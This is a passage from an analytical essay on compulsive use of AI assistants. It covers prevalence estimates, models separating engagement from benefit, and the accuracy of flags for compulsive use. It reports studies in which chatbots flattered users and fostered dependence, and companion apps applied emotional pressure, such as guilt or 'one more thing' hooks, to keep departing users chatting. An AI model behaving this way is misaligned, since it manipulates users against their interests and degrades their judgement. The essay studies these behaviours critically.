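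The 74 used chatbots more often than the other participants, typically several times a day rather than several times a week, but the length of their sessions did not differ reliably. This pattern is consistent with reassurance seeking, which can consist of many very short visits, but also with many other kinds of use. The sample was not representative, because the researchers recruited through a survey site and a newsletter for interns. Microsoft's ethics board approved the study.

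The largest experiment is a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices and to different kinds of conversation. They measured problematic use, which covers excessive and compulsive use and its consequences, on a scale from 1 to 4. After the first week, the average score was 1.20, with a standard deviation of 0.35.

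These two numbers limit how many participants can have had high scores. For any distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of people scoring at least $k$ above the mean satisfies

$$P(X \ge \mu + k) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + k^2}$$

The middle of the scale is 2.5, so $k = 1.3$ and the share is at most $0.1225 / (0.1225 + 1.69)$, or about 7%. The true share was probably well below this, because the bound allows for the most extreme possible distribution. But the middle of the scale is not a diagnostic threshold, and the trial involved only light use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers required, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. People who use an assistant for hours may score quite differently.

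Participants who used ChatGPT more had higher scores for problematic use and emotional dependence at the end of the trial, even after adjusting for their earlier scores. This doesn't show that heavier use caused the problems, because participants chose how long to spend beyond the minimum. Someone having a difficult month might both talk to ChatGPT more and feel worse. OpenAI's *Affective Use Study* says the trial was designed to test how features such as the chatbot's voice affect users. The first version of the results, from March 2025, described several such effects. In what appears to be a later summary, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions and emphasise the link with voluntary use. The trial is therefore not good evidence that any of the features it tested causes compulsive use.

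### The case against "chatbot addiction"

Some researchers think that claims of AI addiction go beyond the evidence. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, point out that new technologies have repeatedly caused moral panics. They counted at least four questionnaires for measuring ChatGPT addiction, all based on the criteria for drug problems. An enthusiastic user can score as addicted on such a questionnaire. Ana, for example, would say yes if asked whether she thinks about her English lessons during the day and whether she would miss them if they stopped.

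They argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, meaning that the person can no longer manage ordinary life. They found no such evidence for chatbots. They warn that if chatbot use is called an addiction without it, people may receive treatment they don't need, and governments may over-regulate tools that do a lot of good.

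The researchers who studied the Reddit entries reply that the posters did describe harm. In 63 of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, the poster said that chatbot use conflicted with other parts of their life, such as schoolwork. Armstrong's patient meets some of the four conditions. She was distressed by her use, found it hard to control, and lost confidence in her writing. But she kept her friends and had no significant impairment in daily life, so by the sceptics' standard she would probably not count as addicted.

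I think both sides can be right. The reports show that some people struggle to stop and suffer for it, which is enough to count as compulsive recurrence. They don't show that chatbot addiction is a distinct disorder or that it is common. The sceptics' paper dates from early 2025, before most of the evidence described above, but little of that evidence is the kind they asked for.

The wider literature has the same weakness. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that researchers used the same words for different things. Some defined dependence on AI as addiction, some as over-reliance, and several did not define it. The questionnaires often measured something other than what the researchers said they were studying. A student who lets ChatGPT write her essays and a man who can't stop asking it about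 his health might both be called "dependent", although they have little in common.

Almost all of the 37 studies used surveys, and most surveyed participants only once. More than half sampled college or university students, and 17 took place in China. The studies consistently link compulsive use with depression, loneliness and social anxiety, but a single survey can't show which came first. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that, among Chinese adolescents followed over time, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health. If the same holds more widely, anxious people may be drawn to chatbots more than chatbots make people anxious. This would fit Hailey, whose anxiety came first. It wouldn't rule out the cycle clinicians describe, in which reassurance keeps an existing anxiety going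 without making it worse.

Better measures of compulsive use would help. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* notes that clinicians still rely on measures such as total screen time, which researchers developed for an earlier internet. Cara's two requests take perhaps three minutes, so by screen time she would be among the lightest users, well below Ana, who spends half an hour rewriting.

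### What the label does to people

Calling a habit an addiction can itself do harm. In a study published in 2025, Ian Anderson and the habit researcher Wendy Wood surveyed 380 Instagram users. Eighteen per cent felt at least somewhat addicted to Instagram, but only about 2% had symptoms consistent with addiction.

In the second part of the study, Anderson and Wood encouraged some people to think of their Instagram use as an addiction, and those people then felt less in control of it. To Vima's *Could it be that we arent as addicted to social media* reports that this part involved 824 adults, many of whom were willing to call themselves addicted even without real symptoms. The finding may matter because people who believe they can't stop have less reason to try. But the study was about Instagram, not AI assistants, and a loss of felt control in a survey may not last or change what anyone does.

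The label could also make the evidence about what a user endorses less reliable. Suppose an assistant tells Ben, who has never thought about it, that sixty requests a month may be a sign of addiction. If a friend asks him the next day why he checks his emails every night, he may well say that he can't help it. He would be repeating the assistant's suggestion, but the friend could easily take it for something Ben had noticed about himself.

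This is a reason to be careful with the word "addiction", but not to avoid the subject. Many of Barkhuff's posters described their behavior as seeking reassurance or confessing, terms they had learned from reading about OCD or from treatment, and asked others how to stop. Hailey herself told her therapist she was worried that she was becoming dependent on ChatGPT. A person can check a specific description, such as "you keep asking whether people are angry with you", against her own experience, and it doesn't imply that she is powerless.

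### A defensible range

A reasonable estimate is that about 0.5% to 5% of people who use general-purpose assistants do so compulsively, with 2% as a working figure. This is a judgement based on indirect evidence.

The prevalence of OCD offers one guide to how many people use AI assistants compulsively. *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* gives lifetime estimates of 1% to 3%. The share of users with AI-related OCD compulsions is probably lower, because some people with a lifetime history of OCD have no current symptoms and many will never involve an assistant in their compulsions. But people with other kinds of anxiety, such as Hailey, can also seek reassurance compulsively, as can people with no diagnosis. Others may use assistants compulsively without seeking reassurance.

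The trial with 981 participants suggests an upper limit for compulsive use, because at most 7% scored in the upper half of the scale for problematic use. Probably far fewer did, though heavy users would push the figure up. The Instagram study suggests a figure near 2%. The 26% of young adults who called themselves dependent on AI would shrink to about 3% if they overestimated as much as the Instagram users did. That comparison is loose, because the two groups used different services and had different ideas of what they were admitting to.

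The figures of 13%, 26% and 31% can't be defended as base rates, because they come from reports of harm, people's own definitions of dependence and a search of an OCD forum. Treating the rate as zero isn't defensible either. Morrin and colleagues cite 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT, and even 0.5% of them would be 4.5 million people. The range also shouldn't be applied to companion and role-play apps, which might have higher rates and feature in most of the Reddit entries that the researchers could classify.

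To decide how to treat Cara, an assistant needs to know what share of the people who repeat themselves as she does are compulsive users. Repetition alone raises the odds of compulsion only modestly. Haciomeroglu asked 53 people with OCD and 591 university students and staff how many times they seek the same reassurance, on a scale from 0 to 4. The patients averaged 2.44. The students and staff averaged 1.74, close to the score for asking two or three times, so ordinary people also do this quite a lot. If the scores follow a bell curve, half of the patients and about 16% of the students and staff would score above the patients' average, which makes a score that high about three times as likely from a patient as from a student or staff member.

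If $p$ is the base rate and a pattern of requests is $L$ times as likely from a compulsive user as from another user, the share of compulsive users among people who show the pattern is

$$\frac{pL}{pL + (1 - p)}$$

The table uses $L = 3$, which comes from Haciomeroglu's figures, and $L = 10$, an invented value for a more informative pattern, such as returning to the same fear within minutes when nothing has changed.

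| Base rate | Share if $L = 3$ | Share if $L = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 2% | 6% | 17% |
| 5% | 14% | 34% |

Even in the most favourable case, about two out of three people the assistant singled out would not be compulsive. To be right more often, it would need evidence that distinguishes Cara from other users much better than the number of times she asks.

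## What can records of use show about why a user returns?

Providers already keep records of how long people stay, when they come back and what they type. But a user who benefits and a user who loses out can leave the same records, and the two are even harder to tell apart when a company has tuned its product to keep people talking. Companies often take a rise in engagement as a sign that people are getting something they want, which is only sometimes correct.

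### Equal use, opposite benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model how well-meaning platforms misread their users. They introduce the model with the example of a host who finds a bowl of potato chips empty and refills it, thinking her guest loves them, when the guest may have been hoping she would take the bowl away. They had feeds of posts and videos in mind, but we can apply the model to an assistant by treating each answer as an item in the feed.

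The model divides the user into two parts. One looks ahead, and its preferences count as what the user really wants. The other reacts on impulse to the latest item. Three quantities then describe the content:

- *Value*, $\bar v$, is the average benefit of an item while the user still wants more.
- *Span*, $q$, is the probability after each item that the user still wants another, so it determines how long they truly want to stay.
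- *Moreishness*, $p$, is the probability that an item draws the user on to the next one by impulse, whether or not they want it.

The model also needs $W$, which is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time that one item takes.

A session has two phases. At first the user wants each item, and this phase lasts for $1/(1-q)$ items on average, with a net gain of $\bar v - W$ from each. Once the user has had enough, impulse may keep them there for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average. These bring no benefit and cost $W$ each. Adding the phases together gives the average use, $T$, and the average benefit, $S$:

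$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Suppose an answer is worth 4 units to Ana or Cara while she still wants one, and the time it takes is worth 3. After each answer, there is an even chance that Ana wants another, and she never asks on impulse. Cara wants only one answer, but after each one there is an even chance that she asks again on impulse.

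| | Ana | Cara |
|---|---|---|
| Span, $q$ | 1/2 | 0 |
| Moreishness, $p$ | 0 | 1/2 |
| Answers wanted per night | 2 | 1 |
| Answers added by impulse | 0 | 1 |
| Average use, $E[T]$ | 2 | 2 |
| Average benefit, $E[S]$ | 2 | −2 |

Over thirty nights each of them gets about sixty answers, but Ana gains 60 units and Cara loses 60.

Longer records of session length wouldn't help a provider tell Ana and Cara apart. Swapping span and moreishness doesn't change the probability of any session length. Both users have a 1/2 chance of stopping after one answer, 1/4 after two, 1/8 after three, and so on.

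Strictly speaking, the model predicts that Cara would never open the assistant. Kleinberg and his co-authors assume that the forward-looking part of the user decides whether to visit and stays away if it expects a loss, so the benefit in their full formula is never below zero. They allow for exceptions, such as a video embedded in another site, which reaches people who didn't choose to visit. Cara's fear has a similar effect, because it leads her to open the assistant before she can consider the decision calmly. The figures in the table therefore leave out the option of staying away.

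Suppose a company gradually makes Ana's assistant more moreish and judges each change by the length of her sessions. As $p$ rises from 0 to 0.4, her average session grows from 2 answers to about 2.7, while her benefit falls from 2 units to 0. If $p$ rises any further, she stops using the assistant. Until then, the company would see her sessions getting longer and count each change as a success.

Moreishness isn't always bad, since a livelier explanation might both hold Ana's attention and teach her more. It also isn't the only reason use and benefit can diverge. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that maximises use differs from the content that maximises benefit, the use-maximising content must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. A long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done is an example of the second case. An assistant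 that needs four exchanges to fix an email, instead of one, would raise its engagement in the same way without appealing to impulse.

The model leaves out much of what earlier sections described. Its quantities stay fixed, so it can't represent a habit forming or an urge growing with use, and the researchers say that moreishness lacks some of the features of addiction. But letting those quantities change would give the provider more unknowns to estimate from the same session lengths.

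### When the product supplies the reason to stay

The answers people most like to return to may not be the ones that help them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery. They found that eleven language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, all in the United States.

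In the most realistic experiment in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and another to treat them as the opposite. People who talked to the flattering version rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

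The 13% is a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale of intention, and the experiment didn't measure whether people actually went back. It also had no neutral chatbot, so participants may have been avoiding the critical chatbot as much as they were seeking the flattering one. But it shows that adding ratings to the records may not make clear why people return. One man might return each week because the assistant gives him good advice about his marriage, and another because it always takes his side, and both might give it five stars.

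Some products go further and try to persuade users to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or sources of emotional support. They sent each app 200 farewells, each after four exchanges in which GPT-4o played the user. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. None of the replies from the sixth app, a wellbeing service called Flourish, did this.

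Flourish shows that a company can build a companion without such replies, but the audit doesn't establish why the other apps produce them. Their owners earn more when people stay longer, so they may have tuned the chatbots to encourage that. The underlying models may also just be imitating clingy characters from fiction.

To measure the effect, the researchers built an AI companion and had 1,161 adults chat with it for fifteen minutes. Each participant then sent a farewell and got one of six replies, chosen at random. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

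| Reply to the farewell | Further messages (average) | Further seconds (average) |
|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| A hint that the chatbot has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in a described action | 1.59 | 63 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| A plea that the chatbot needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |

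After the chat, participants rated how much enjoyment, curiosity, guilt and anger they had felt on reading the reply. Neither enjoyment nor guilt accounted for a significant part of any effect. Curiosity accounted for part of the effect of the hint. Anger accounted for part of the increase in messages after every kind of pressure, but not for the extra time, perhaps because annoyed people sent a short retort and left. This evidence is weaker than the table, because the researchers assigned the replies at random but could not assign the feelings, which participants rated from memory.

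The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote at least once more after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of these, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, and one offered to come back after eight o'clock. A count of messages would record these responses as added engagement, although their text shows that most of the participants were trying to leave.

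These farewells probably have little direct effect on people like Ana and Ben. In three sets of conversations with companions and other chatbots, only 12% to 23% contained a farewell, and someone checking an email has even less reason to say goodbye. But an assistant can prolong a conversation in less dramatic ways. If it ended every answer to Cara by offering an even softer version of her email, she might well accept. De Freitas and colleagues did not test such offers.

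### Inferring value from return visits

A provider can also look at whether people come back. Kleinberg and his co-authors suggest that if sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content has probably become more moreish. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta, 2024) turns a similar idea into a method for estimating what an individual user values. The method assumes that a session that merely appeals to impulse may bring someone back soon, but that this effect fades quickly, while the effect of a useful session lasts.

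They model visits as a self-exciting process, in which each visit makes further visits more likely for a while, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. The expected rate of visits at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left[ \alpha_1 \beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + \alpha_2 \beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')} \right]$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant base rate, and the sum runs over all the user's past visits, at times $t'$. The first term in the brackets is the impulse left over from a visit, and the second is the lasting effect of its utility. On average, one visit triggers $\alpha_1$ further visits through impulse and $\alpha_2$ through utility, and both numbers depend on what the user saw during the visit. The impulse effect decays at rate $\beta_1$, and the utility effect decays at the slower rate $\beta_2$.

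The researchers mostly used a decay rate of 4 for the impulse term and 1 for the utility term. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are equal, the impulse term starts out four times as strong as the utility term, but after one unit of time it is only a fifth as strong. Because the two terms fade at different speeds, a program can compare visits after sessions with different content and estimate which content produces the early spike and which produces the long tail.

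Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no two settings of the model's parameters produce the same pattern of visits, so the pattern determines how much each term contributes. They also prove that maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting the model, converges on the true values as the amount of data grows. The conditions require, among other things, that the two decay rates differ, that the content varies enough, and that what the user sees in a session doesn't depend on when they visited before. Assistant use routinely violates the last condition. For example, Cara asks her question at ten past eleven only because she already asked one at eleven, so what she sees the second time depends on her earlier visit.

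The researchers tested the method only on artificial data generated from the model itself. It recovered the true values well when the decay rates were far apart, but when the rates were equal it could not separate what the simulated user found useful from what was merely moreish. It also needed a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each to learn about a single simulated user. Someone who opened an assistant twice a day would take about 1,400 years to produce that many sessions, although a provider could pool the records of similar users.

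A more basic problem is that the mathematics only separates a fast effect from a slow one. The researchers assume that the slow effect is utility, but habits and compulsions can be slow too. Cara's return after ten minutes would look like impulse. But the relief she gets also makes her more likely to ask again the next night, and for months afterwards, and the model would count this lasting effect as utility. If a developer used these estimates to choose what the assistant should say, the assistant might learn to give Cara more of whatever reassured her best.

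Ben's habit has outlasted the value he once got from his checks. If each check strengthens the habit for weeks, the model would again attribute his visits to utility. If he comes at eleven regardless of what happened the night before, most of his visits would count toward the base rate, which the model doesn't attribute to either cause.

The assumption can also fail in the opposite direction. If an assistant taught Ana so well that she no longer needed it, she would stop returning, and the method might rate the lessons as being of little use. Feeds of news and videos rarely have this problem, because there is always more to watch, but people often go to an assistant with a task they hope to finish.

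Agarwal and his co-authors say that they do not model long-term addictive behaviour, and that people may keep returning to a platform that doesn't serve their long-term goals. But they cite other research that found a link between utility and long-term retention, so they think return visits should still, on the whole, be a better guide to utility than engagement is. That is plausible when choosing between two designs of a feed with millions of users. It helps much less when judging one person's use, because the assumption fails for people like Cara.

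### How well real records do

Results from real usage data are modest. One study of TikTok surveyed 1,590 people and collected usage records that 107 users donated. Classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into groups, found the likely addicted users only moderately well, with an F1 score of about 0.55. This score combines precision, the share of flagged people who really belong to the group, with recall, the share of the group that the classifier finds:

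$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A classifier with an F1 of 0.55 might find 55% of the addicted users and be right about 55% of the people it flags, or it might find 80% and be right about only 42%.

An assistant's records may not do equally well. Compulsive use of TikTok probably involves a lot of watching, which a log measures directly, whereas Cara's checks take three minutes a night. But an assistant's records contain the user's own words, which may reveal much more than viewing times.

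Habit is also hard to infer from the amount of use. *Quantifying digital habits* (2025) used data on 6,816 people and found that self-reported habit correlated with use at only 0.28 to 0.32, which means the two shared only about 8% to 10% of their variance. People may be poor judges of their own habits, which would weaken the correlation. But even with accurate reports, we wouldn't expect a very strong correlation, because a person can respond automatically to a cue that comes up only once a week.

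A measure that takes cues into account is how well a person's preceding actions predict what they do next. The association rules described earlier test one cue at a time, while this measure takes all the preceding actions together. Let $A$ be whether the next action is opening the assistant, and let $C$ be the action just before it. If $H$ is entropy, the measure of spread introduced earlier, the share of the uncertainty about $A$ that $C$ removes is

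$$1 - \frac{H(A \mid C)}{H(A)}$$

Suppose that Ben's devices record 1,000 actions in a month. He closes his inbox 30 times and opens the assistant immediately after each one, and at no other time. Knowing his last action therefore removes all uncertainty about whether he will open the assistant next, and he scores 1. Another user also closes her inbox 30 times and opens the assistant 30 times, but only 15 of these openings come immediately after she closes the inbox, and the other 15 follow no pattern. She scores about 0.27. Both opened the assistant 30 times, so a count of uses would not distinguish them.

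This is probably a better way to look for habit than counting, but like the association rules, it can't distinguish Ben's habit from Ana's plan to study. Cara's second question is also highly predictable, because it always follows the answer to her first. And the measure requires a record of what people do before they open the assistant, which often happens in other programs.

### Signs an assistant could look for

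An assistant or its provider could look for more specific signs. The table lists the most promising ones, with other explanations for each. In the last column, "one chat" means the assistant can see the sign in the current conversation, "memory" means it also needs earlier conversations and their times, and "provider" means only the company's logs would show it.

| Sign | Could suggest | Also fits | Visible in |
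|---|---|---|---|
| Requests at the same time every day | Habit | A planned lesson, fixed working hours | Memory |
| A return within minutes | Compulsion | A poor first answer, a new fact | One chat, or memory if the user starts a new one |
| Rewording a question the assistant has already answered | Compulsion | A misunderstanding, a detail the user left out | One chat, or memory if the user starts a new one |
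| Leaving before there was time to read the answer | Habit | Copying the answer to read elsewhere, finding what was needed in the first line | Provider |
| More requests but flat or falling ratings | "Wanting" without liking | More work to do, a worse assistant, higher standards | Provider |
| More messages after a goodbye | Pressure to stay | Politeness, an afterthought | One chat |
| Stated regret, such as "I should stop asking this" | Lack of endorsement | A joke, shame about something harmless | One chat |

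Rewording a question shows more about why a user returned than timing does, especially when the user adds nothing that could change the answer. An assistant can check for new information by comparing the two messages, though the user may have learned something without mentioning it.

Unread answers are the most direct sign that a user doesn't care what the answers say. If the app records that Ben closes each answer after two seconds, he can't have read it. But Ana might close an answer just as quickly on a busy night, after copying the corrected email into a document to study in the morning. The provider would need to know what she did with the text after she left the app.

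Stated regret is the only sign in the table that bears directly on endorsement. It is stronger evidence if the user repeats it on different days, and weaker if, like Eve with her romance stories, they can't name anything wrong with what they are doing. We can infer little from its absence, because a user like Cara, who types her question about the email when she is frightened, has no particular reason to add that she wishes she weren't asking.

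Several signs together are stronger evidence than one, but a program can overestimate how much stronger. Suppose compulsive users are three times as likely as anyone else to return within minutes, and also three times as likely to reword a question. If the two signs were independent within each group, seeing both would multiply the odds of compulsion by nine. But people who reword a question usually do so within minutes, and if the signs always came together, seeing both would multiply the odds by only three.

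The information available to an assistant also depends on how people use it. If Cara opens a new chat each time she asks about the same email, an assistant without memory has access to only one request at a time. An assistant with memory can connect the requests, though it may also confuse family members who share an account. The provider has the most complete records, but they cover only its own product. If Cara asked one chatbot at eleven and a rival ten minutes later, neither company's records would show that she had repeated her question.

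### How often a flag would be right

Suppose that a provider combines all these signs into a single flag for compulsive use. It catches 80% of compulsive users, which is its sensitivity, and correctly leaves alone 90% of everyone else, which is its specificity. These figures are invented and may well be too generous, given how the TikTok classifiers did. For the share of users who are compulsive we can take 2%, the working estimate from the previous section. Among 10,000 users, the flag would give these results:

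| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsive users | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Other users | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,140 people flagged, 160 are compulsive users, so about 14% of the flags are correct. For every user like Cara, about six who are more like Ana or Grace are also flagged. The share of correct flags would fall to about 4% if only 0.5% of users were compulsive, and rise to about 30% if 5% were.

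The flag is so often wrong mainly because compulsive users are rare. If half of the 10,000 users were compulsive, 89% of the users it flagged would be compulsive, and its F1 score would be 0.84. When only 2% are compulsive, its F1 score is 0.24. A classifier that does well in a study with many severely affected people can therefore do badly when a company applies it to all its users.

If 2% of users are compulsive, a flag will be right more often than not only if it is more than 49 times as likely to pick out a compulsive user as anyone else. A flag that catches 80% of compulsive users could then wrongly flag no more than about 1.6% of other users, instead of 10%. None of the signs in the table seems likely to be that accurate alone, except perhaps a clear and repeated statement from the user that they want to stop, and many compulsive users will never type one.

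The absence of a flag is more informative than a flag. Of the 8,860 people who are not flagged, only 40, or about 0.5%, are compulsive users, compared with 2% of everyone tested. But those 40 are a fifth of all the compulsive users, and they may include people whose requests are too brief or too scattered to form a pattern.

Repeating the test every month would correct only some of its errors. Repetition helps when errors are random, as when a noisy thermometer reads high one day and low the next, but many of this test's errors would not be random. If Ana's regular hours and frequent follow-up questions trigger the flag in March, they will probably trigger it again in April, because she will still be studying English at eleven o'clock.

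## Can the assistant find out by asking or by trying a pause?

If Ana triggers a flag every month, the simplest remedy is to ask her about it. She could explain that she is studying English, which no one could tell from the times of her requests. Asking is also the most direct method, because endorsement depends on what the person thinks. But people misjudge their own motives, and they may approve tonight of something they regret tomorrow. The choices they make in advance and what happens when they stop for a while are usually better evidence.

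### Why people misread their own habits

*Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* (Mazar and Wood, 2022) compared people's explanations of their behaviour with what actually predicted it. In one study, 112 American college students rated tiredness as about twice as important as habit in making them drink coffee. The researchers then recorded the students' tiredness and coffee drinking every two hours for a week. Miller's *Wake up and smell the habit* reports that habit mattered as much as tiredness.

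In the other study, 809 adults recalled a happy, unhappy or neutral memory and then pressed keys repeatedly. The researchers asked if they would help by doing some extra trials, and participants answered by pressing a "yes" or "no" key. People who had practised the "no" key more were more likely to refuse than people who had practised both equally, but participants tended to attribute their answers to mood. This is firmer evidence than the coffee study because the researchers created the habit themselves, though a few minutes of key-pressing is a very small habit.

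Participants made the same mistake when the researchers paid them to be accurate and when they explained other people's behaviour, so vanity alone doesn't explain it. *Underestimating Habits* (Tang, 2023) summarises earlier work in which smokers also made this mistake, blaming their smoking on bad moods that barely predicted when they smoked.

If an assistant asks Ben why he checks his emails every night, he may say that he worries about mistakes. That would make him sound like Cara, though the real trigger is closing his inbox. Or he may say that he wants to improve his English, which was true when he started. Both answers would be sincere, but either could lead the assistant to put him in the wrong group.

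Ben can be wrong about the cause and still know whether he wants to carry on. But endorsement means approving of the desire that actually moves him, and he may be approving of a motive he no longer has. An assistant with access to his history could help by describing the pattern before asking for his opinion. It could say, "You usually ask within a minute of closing your inbox, and you close most answers within two seconds." Ben can check that description, then say whether he is happy with the pattern without working out why he does it.

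### Approval at the time and regret afterwards

People's ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, suggest that approval can depend on when they give it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade conversations for "disempowerment potential", from none to severe. This is the risk that an exchange leads users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their values.

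In a week's sample of 1.5 million conversations, severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. The researchers also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a larger share of thumbs up than average.

The share fell below average when a conversation contained signs that the harm had happened, for example when a user had sent a message the assistant wrote and now regretted it. Some of these users said things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The method partly explains this contrast, because the researchers often identified the harm by the user's regret, and people who have just expressed regret would naturally give a thumbs down. The study also didn't ask the same person to rate the same exchange twice,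 so it can't show how often people change their minds. Anthropic adds that the people who leave feedback may not be typical users.

Users who came to believe something false, and seemed to have acted on it, still gave more thumbs up than average. So waiting until afterwards to ask doesn't help if the person never discovers the problem. Dan, for example, thinks his nightly hour of checking takes five minutes, and he could look back on it with satisfaction for years.

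Sharma and colleagues found some people who sounded like Cara. In one group of conversations with severe signs of dependence, users kept coming back although they had said they meant to act independently. Cara would be easy to miss, though, because the researchers examined each conversation alone. Their grading scheme lists "should I send this now?" as an example of mild direction-seeking, and each of Cara's requests is about as innocuous.

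### Three questions for Cara

The wording of a question matters as well as the timing. The table gives our guesses at how Ana, Ben and Cara would answer three questions, based on how they have behaved so far.

| Question | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this helpful?" | Yes | Yes, or "I suppose so" | Yes |
| "Would you want to be asking this next month?" | Yes, unless she hopes to have finished | No settled view | No, if she is calm |
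| "Would you want me to answer if you ask again tonight?" | Yes | Doesn't mind | No at breakfast, yes at eleven |

The question products most often show users, "Is this helpful?", is nearly useless here because Cara is complaining about having to ask, not about the answer.

Asking Ana about next month is better because it invites her to judge the whole pattern instead of just tonight's email. But she might say no because she hopes her English will be good enough by then, and Eve might say no to another month of romance stories out of shame. A clearer question for Ana would be "If you still have emails like these next month, would you want to go on checking them this way?" If anyone says no, the assistant should ask what they would like to change, since Ana and Eve might have no change in mind.

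The third question is the most specific. Cara can picture the moment it describes, and she could say that she'd like one answer but not a second. The question works only if the assistant asks it well before eleven. At eleven, the assistant would be asking a frightened person whether she wants the thing that will relieve her fear, and Levy's work on shifting judgement suggests that even a sincere yes would then tell us little. The question could also sound like a threat. Ana might think the assistant is about to ration her lessons, and Cara might feel reproached.

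Users may also say what they think the assistant wants to hear (a demand effect). "Do you feel you're relying on me too much?" and "Shall I check tomorrow's email as well?" both invite a yes. Cara seems especially likely to respond this way, since she fears giving offence. It would help to present the options as equally acceptable: "Some people like checking every email and others would rather do it less. Which is closer to you, or do you not have a view?" Ben needs the last option because otherwise he has to invent an opinion.

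### Choices that bind the future

Cara's answer to the third question would mean more if the assistant were going to act on it. Economists use this approach when they offer people a way to restrict what they can do later and see who takes it. People who expect to follow their own plans don't need such a restriction, so wanting one suggests that they expect to give in to something.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used the method on social media in *Digital Addiction* (2022). About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen 60% could also set themselves a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When time ran out, some users could override the limit immediately, some had to wait two, five or twenty minutes for more time, and some couldn't get more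 at all.

The limits were optional, but 89% of this group set one tight enough to restrict them, and 78% still had one in the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. When Allcott and colleagues offered them money to give up the limits for three weeks, they wanted $4.20 on average, and 58% were willing to turn down some money to keep them.

At the start, only 23% of participants said they were moderately or very interested in limits. If the researchers had relied on that question, they would have greatly underestimated how many people would use one. But they also used the surveys to guide people through setting limits and to encourage them to match the limits to their own ideal. The researchers think that offering the feature alone would have had less effect.

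A separate part of the experiment measured habit and found that using the apps less for a while made people want them less. For three weeks the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use, which fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less for the three weeks after that.

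Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a model. Let $u(x)$ be the benefit that a person sees, in advance, in an amount of use $x$. When the time comes, they choose as if the benefit were

$$u(x) + \gamma x$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the temptation. In advance, they expect a temptation of $\tilde\gamma$, which may be smaller than $\gamma$. The model also includes a stock of habit, which grows with use and raises later demand, so giving in today makes tomorrow harder. On these assumptions, temptation accounted for 31% of the participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day.

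That figure can't be applied to assistants. It comes from volunteers during the first months of the pandemic, and it depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds. It is also an average, and people vary widely. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later brief with almost the same title, estimates that temptation added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A person who limits herself to half an hour of Instagram presumably still wants that half hour, and the brief also notes that people can get a lot of value from something they use more than they'd like.

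### Why refusing a limit proves little

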